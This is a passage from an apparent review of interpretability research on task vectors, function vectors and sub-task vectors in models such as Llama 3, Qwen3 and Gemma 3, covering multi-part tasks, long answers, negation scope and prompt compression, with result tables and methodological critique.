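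It is also unclear whether the clusters are units the model itself uses. K-means produces 50 clusters when set to 50, whether or not the states fall into natural groups. It also puts each token in exactly one cluster, even if the token both completes a sum and prepares a check, as the total lengths seem to. Comparisons between solutions were nearly the same with 50 clusters as with 100, with a correlation above 0.98, and changed little across the middle layers, so the shares of clusters are a stable way to compare solutions. But this doesn't show that each cluster is one operation, because splitting every cluster in half would leave such comparisons almost unchanged.

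Some of the 50 clusters look like halves of this kind. GPT-4o gave three of them the same label, "Edge weights in path calculations". Researchers could build a vector from each and inject them separately. If all three had the same effect, the clustering would have divided one operation into three, and if the effects differed, the labels would be too coarse. A vector from a random group of tokens in the same solutions would be a useful control, since it would contain whatever the heads write throughout the text but nothing specific to a step.

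## Tasks with several parts and long outputs

The vectors for reasoning steps each encouraged one kind of step in a long solution, while nearly all the vectors for whole tasks only had to produce a word. Whether one vector can specify a whole task with a multi-part answer is a separate question.

### Three thousand everyday tasks

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks, while Tikhonov and colleagues tested 3,096, derived from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for training language models. Tikhonov's group used a language model to select the instructions that would suit at least 30 different inputs, and then to write 30 input-output pairs for each.

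The answers vary too much for exact matching, so a language model gave each one two grades from 0 to 10, for format and for correctness. In a classification task, any label gets a high format grade, even the wrong one. One person graded 50 answers by the same rules and mostly agreed with the model. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 for format and 0.85 for correctness.

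Task vectors worked best from layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The best layer was much the same across very different types of task, but some categories kept strong performance with a single vector while others lost a great deal of it. Tikhonov and colleagues traced a composite task token by token to find out what a single vector might be missing.

### From a car's description to its attributes

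The task is to turn a description of a car into JSON, a text format that lists named attributes with their values. The answer in the last demonstration lists the colour as green, the city as Berlin, and then the car's model. The new description is of a gray AMG GT in Vancouver.

At each step of the new answer, Tikhonov and colleagues overwrote the current hidden state at layer 15 with the state of one token from the demonstration's answer. They tried every token of that answer and noted which ones made the model produce the right next token:

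- "color" needed the state of the opening bracket and quotation mark.
- "city" and "model" each needed the state of the comma before the same word in the demonstration.
- "gray" needed the state of the colon before "green".
- "V", the start of "Vancouver", needed the state of the colon before "Berlin".
- "AM", the start of "AMG", needed the state of the colon before the demonstration's model.

The colon before "green" did not make the model write "green". It apparently carried something like "now give the car's colour", which the model applied to the new description. Tikhonov and colleagues call these states sub-task vectors. They compared them with an ordinary task vector, injected once at the arrow, on 100 pairs of a demonstration and a new description. The table gives the average probability of the right token:

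| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Sub-task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector at the arrow made almost no difference to any of the six tokens. The language model was already fairly good at predicting the city and the model without help, presumably because the text before them contained the attribute's name. But the comparison is a little unfair to the single vector, because the table leaves out the opening bracket, which comes right after the arrow and is the token the vector is best placed to produce.

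The rows for attribute names are also weaker evidence than the rows for values. "Color" is the same in every example, so the state before it may just encode that word. The values differ between the demonstration and the new car, so the vectors for values must encode some kind of instruction.

Dong and colleagues had gained little from extra vectors on two-way tasks. However, they inserted those vectors at the arrows in the demonstrations, whereas the vectors discussed here go into the answer itself.

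### When a usable vector forms

The car example suggests that the model prepares each part just before it needs it. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on simple tasks first. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion.

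Each example in Li and colleagues' prompts has a line such as "Q: true" and a line such as "A: false", so five tokens are the same in every example: "Q", its colon, the line break, "A" and its colon. They saved the hidden state at each of the five and used it to overwrite the hidden state at the same token in a bare prompt, searching for the best layer each time. Overwriting at the colon after "A" restored the task, while overwriting at the other four restored almost nothing on most tasks.

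Information about the task is nevertheless present at all five. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each layer and token to identify which of 14 tasks a hidden state came from, and the classifiers were almost always right once the prompt contained a full example. Differences in vocabulary would make some tasks easy to tell apart, but the classifiers also did well on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary. So a hidden state can contain enough information to identify the task without causing the model to perform it.

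The division is not absolute, since Li and colleagues partly restored some tasks by injecting the state from the colon after "Q" at the colon after "A". A classifier trained only on the other tokens also identified the tasks at the final colon, with perfect accuracy for single-answer tasks and about 75 to 80% accuracy for operations on lists.

On 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors restored more accuracy when they came from prompts with more examples, up to 32, and they kept a fairly constant share of the accuracy that the examples themselves gave. In Llama 3.1 8B, Yang and colleagues found that more examples activated more of the heads whose output names the task and made their outputs stronger. On 14 of 17 tasks, the number of active heads or the strength of their outputs rose with accuracy.

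The two exceptions were counting tasks, such as finding how many of "snake, gold, indigo" are colours. The Gemma 3 models got much better at these with examples, but vectors from 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. Counting needs a running total, and Li and colleagues suggest that either the model does not condense this work into one state or injecting the state cannot restart it. The same two tasks failed in Qwen3, along with English-to-French translation and picking the first of five words, so the tasks that fail vary between models.

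### Function vectors in Gemma 3

Li and colleagues also tried function vectors, ranking the heads separately for each task and summing 16 to 80 of them, depending on model size. In Qwen3 the results matched those for task vectors. Usable function vectors formed mainly at the colon before the answer, and in multi-part tasks they had the same limits as task vectors.

Li and colleagues could not get function vectors to restore the tasks in bare prompts in Gemma 3. They suspect that the added vector is too weak because of how Gemma 3 rescales its activations and because its residual stream grows through the layers. This is plausible, since Da Silva and colleagues got many function vectors to work by increasing their magnitude, and function vectors from Gemma 2 2B do work on several tasks. But Li and colleagues did not test a stronger injection in Gemma 3. Their result that the two kinds of vector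 behave alike therefore rests on Qwen3 alone, and it is still unknown whether a few heads in Gemma 3 carry enough of the task.

### How much of the answer one vector covers

Li and colleagues then tested tasks with longer answers. Some tasks repeat one operation, such as giving the opposites of three words, and some rearrange a list. Six others mix operations; for example, "upper, Greece, artists" should give "lower, Athens, artistes". They injected the vector from the colon before the answer, as usual, and scored each word of the answer separately.

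On some of the repeated and list tasks, the vector's effect lasted for the whole answer, while on others it weakened partway through. On the mixed tasks, the vector produced the first word and then had no effect, so the vector for "opposite, capital, French" in practice works only as a vector for "opposite".

They then looked for the missing operations at the commas. They took the state of a comma, such as the one before the second word, from a prompt with eight examples and injected it at the same comma in a bare prompt. Averaged over the mixed tasks, the Gemma 3 models got the next word right 30 to 46% of the time and the Qwen3 models 20 to 29%. Both got later words right less than 2% of the time. Injecting the colon's state at the commas instead gave almost no right answers. Each state therefore helps with the next part of the answer and little else, which agrees well with the car example.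 However, the comma states did less well than vectors for single tasks, and Li and colleagues suggest that the colon and the comma each hold some of what a later operation needs.

A vector can even do harm outside its own position. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts, from the final hidden state $h$ on a bare prompt, how examples would have changed it. The vector they add is

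$$v = W h$$

so it varies with the query. They fitted $W$ either at the first token of the answer or at all of them, and injected $v$ either once or at every step. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on English-to-French translation, news summaries and school-level maths problems. The first two columns are standard measures of overlap with a reference text, and the third is the percentage of right answers:

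| | Translation | Summaries | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 28.4 | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| Eight examples (maths), or the usual demonstrations | 35.7 | 36.1 | 49.7 |
| Fitted at first token, injected once | 30.5 | 26.0 | 20.4 |
| Fitted at all tokens, injected at all | 29.9 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
| Fitted at first token, injected at all | 17.2 | 21.0 | 1.6 |

Repeating the correction for the first token at every step nearly destroyed the model's ability to do the maths. None of the variants worked nearly as well as the examples. However, this method is a poor test of what a mid-layer vector could do, because it acts after the last layer, so no later layer can process the correction.

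### Long answers that need more than one vector

Length alone is not what defeats a single vector. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, gave models sequences of 5 to 12 letters and asked them to capitalise the sequence, reverse it, or remove repeated letters. All three tasks have long answers, and without examples or a vector the models scored zero. The table gives the percentage of sequences with a fully correct answer:

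| Model and task | Eight examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, capitalise | 100 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B, reverse | 67 | 9 | 21 | 60 |
| Qwen3 8B, remove repeats | 77 | 9 | 57 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, capitalise | 100 | 88 | 51 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reverse | 48 | 6 | 6 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, remove repeats | 38 | 2 | 2 | 28 |

A task vector is nearly enough for capitalising a list of letters. Once the model has written "E D G", it can tell from its own output what to do next, so the vector may only be needed at the start. To reverse the list, the model has to find the letter that comes before the one it has just copied in the input, and to remove repeats, it has to check each letter against those it has already written.

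The last column is their own method, which replays the effect of the examples at every layer. For a single attention head they split the output into two parts:

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u$ is what the head writes when the examples are in the prompt, and $u'$ is what it would write if it could not attend to them. The number $w$ is the share of attention that stays on the query and the answer so far, and $b$ is what the head reads from the examples. If 75% of a head's attention goes to the examples, $w$ is 0.25. The equation is exact for any one prompt. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues average $w$ and $b$ over 32 prompts and apply them to new queries without examples. The result still depends on the query, because $w$ multiplies $u'$.

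The operator recovered most of what the examples give, even on reversal. Applying it at only some tokens in Qwen3 4B showed where it mattered. The fixed words of the prompt ("Input:" and "Output:") were enough for capitalising and for translating single words, but gave only 8% on reversal. Also applying it at the letters of the input raised this to 18%, and including the answer's own tokens raised it to 39%, compared with 44% with the examples. For removing repeats, the answer's tokens mattered more than the input's.

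This is much larger than a task vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, $b$ alone has 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, or about 131,000 for each kind of position, while a task vector has 4,096 in total. Keeping only the most important 20% of the combinations of layer and token preserved nearly all the accuracy on capitalising and reversal, but keeping 1% mostly gave results near zero. The information about reversal is therefore sparse but not confined to a single combination of layer and token.

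### Finding what "not" applies to

Yanaka and Yamamoto tested negation in ordinary sentences, using product reviews in which people had marked the negating word and its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often". To find out whether a vector from some negated sentences would work on others, they used a test set of 1,078 sentences with combinations of words that do not occur in the examples.

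They gave GPT-J and Qwen3 4B ten examples, without instructions, and asked for the negating word or the scope. The models returned the scope in one of several formats. These are the accuracies with the examples, next to a simple rule for each format:

| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3 4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negating word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% (always "not") |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% (everything from the negating word on) |
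| Put the scope in brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% (same) |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% (last word of the sentence) |

They then extracted function vectors and task vectors and tested them on unseen sentences without examples, counting only sentences that the model had got right when given examples. For answers of several tokens, they added the function vector at every token. For finding the negating word, accuracy at the best layers was about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3 4B, as high as for opposites. For finding the scope, accuracy ranged from 0 to 50%, depending on the model, the format and the type of vector. Task vectors did better than function vectors.

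So the vectors generalise to new sentences for one task but mostly not for the other. The success is less impressive than it looks, because a vector that just made the model write "not" might score as high as one that represents the search for a negating word. Always answering "not" does slightly better on the full test set than either model does with ten examples, and the sentences a model got right could all be ones where "not" is the answer. Leaving out the sentences where "not" is the answer would settle this.

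Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the vectors may fail on scope because extracting several tokens is hard to recognise as a task, or because the models do not learn the idea of scope from the examples. The vectors also did poorly in the single-word format, which weakens the first explanation. To name the last word of the scope, a model has to work out where the scope ends. As with counting colours, this intermediate result never appears in the answer. But even with examples, the models answer correctly in the single-word format less than a third of the time, so there may be little task representation to extract.

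### Parts that combine, or no compact task

These results can be read in two ways. The first is that a composite task does consist of parts. The car task is a series of small operations, each with its own vector, and the model combines them by writing their results one after another. This avoids the order problem that sums of vectors have, because each vector acts at its own place in the text. The second is that the model has no representation of the whole task. It works out what to do next at each token, with the examples in view, and a "sub-task vector" only captures the state of that work at one point. A compact vector would then exist only for tasks short enough that one such state is sufficient.

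The experiments on cars and commas are not enough to decide between these readings. A hidden state shortly before an answer always contains information about what comes next, so patching it is almost guaranteed to have some success. The vector does adapt to the new input, giving "gray" where the demonstration had "green", which supports the first reading. But a primitive must also work in other tasks, and both studies used each vector in the same composite task it came from.

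Li and colleagues have indirect evidence on this. They compared vectors for the task of giving opposites when it stood alone, was repeated three times, or came first in a series of operations. In a two-dimensional map of all the task vectors, the three groups were close together but distinct, although they all lead the model to the same kind of answer. The vectors may share one component and differ slightly in the rest, or the model may build three related vectors separately. The later words in the prompts also differ, which might be enough to separate the groups.

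Xiong, Sinha and colleagues tested whether an operator from one long task works on another. An operator from school-level maths problems raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on competition problems from 23.6% to 51.2%, exactly as much as an operator from competition problems did. In Qwen3 8B, the school-level operator raised accuracy from 19.0% to 41.8%, while the competition operator raised it to 50.6%. They interpret this as evidence of a reusable component of step-by-step reasoning. But they scored whatever followed the phrase "The answer is", which appears in all the examples and not in the bare prompts, so an operator that only taught the model to finish with this phrase would also transfer. On multiple-choice science questions, where the answer is a letter, the school-level operator gave Qwen3 8B no gain.

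A single vector seems able to hold a complicated task, which weakens the second reading. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to weight the hidden states of a prompt's tokens and sum them into one vector, which they injected at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B in place of the prompt. On simple tasks, accuracy was 85.4% when the vector replaced the instructions and 86.9% with the full text. When the vector held a science question and the model saw only the four options, accuracy was 77%, against about 25% for guessing. They also optimised one vector to carry several tasks at once. All these answers are short, and a trained compressor can find vectors that the model would never produce on its own. Still, limited capacity probably doesn't explain why the extracted vectors cover only one part of an answer. Li and colleagues suggest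 instead that models learn to set up only as much of a task as they need, when they need it.

The two readings may therefore suit different tasks. Separate vectors work reasonably well when the parts of an answer are independent, as in the car and mixed tasks. A single vector mostly fails when the model has to track a count, a position or a boundary to answer, even if the answer is one word. However, with a function vector, Qwen3 8B reached 57% accuracy on removing repeats, about three quarters of its accuracy with examples.

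Even reversal may involve a reusable step. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues compared two setups. One used a separate operator for each of the first 12 positions in the input and in the answer, and the other used one averaged operator for all input positions and another for all answer positions. Averaging improved results on reversal in all four models, by 2 to 10 percentage points. They attribute this partly to noise, because 12 operators need 12 times as many estimates from the same data. But the averaged version could not work if each letter of the answer needed its own instruction. The model therefore seems to repeat one step, though starting it takes changes at many layers and tokens.
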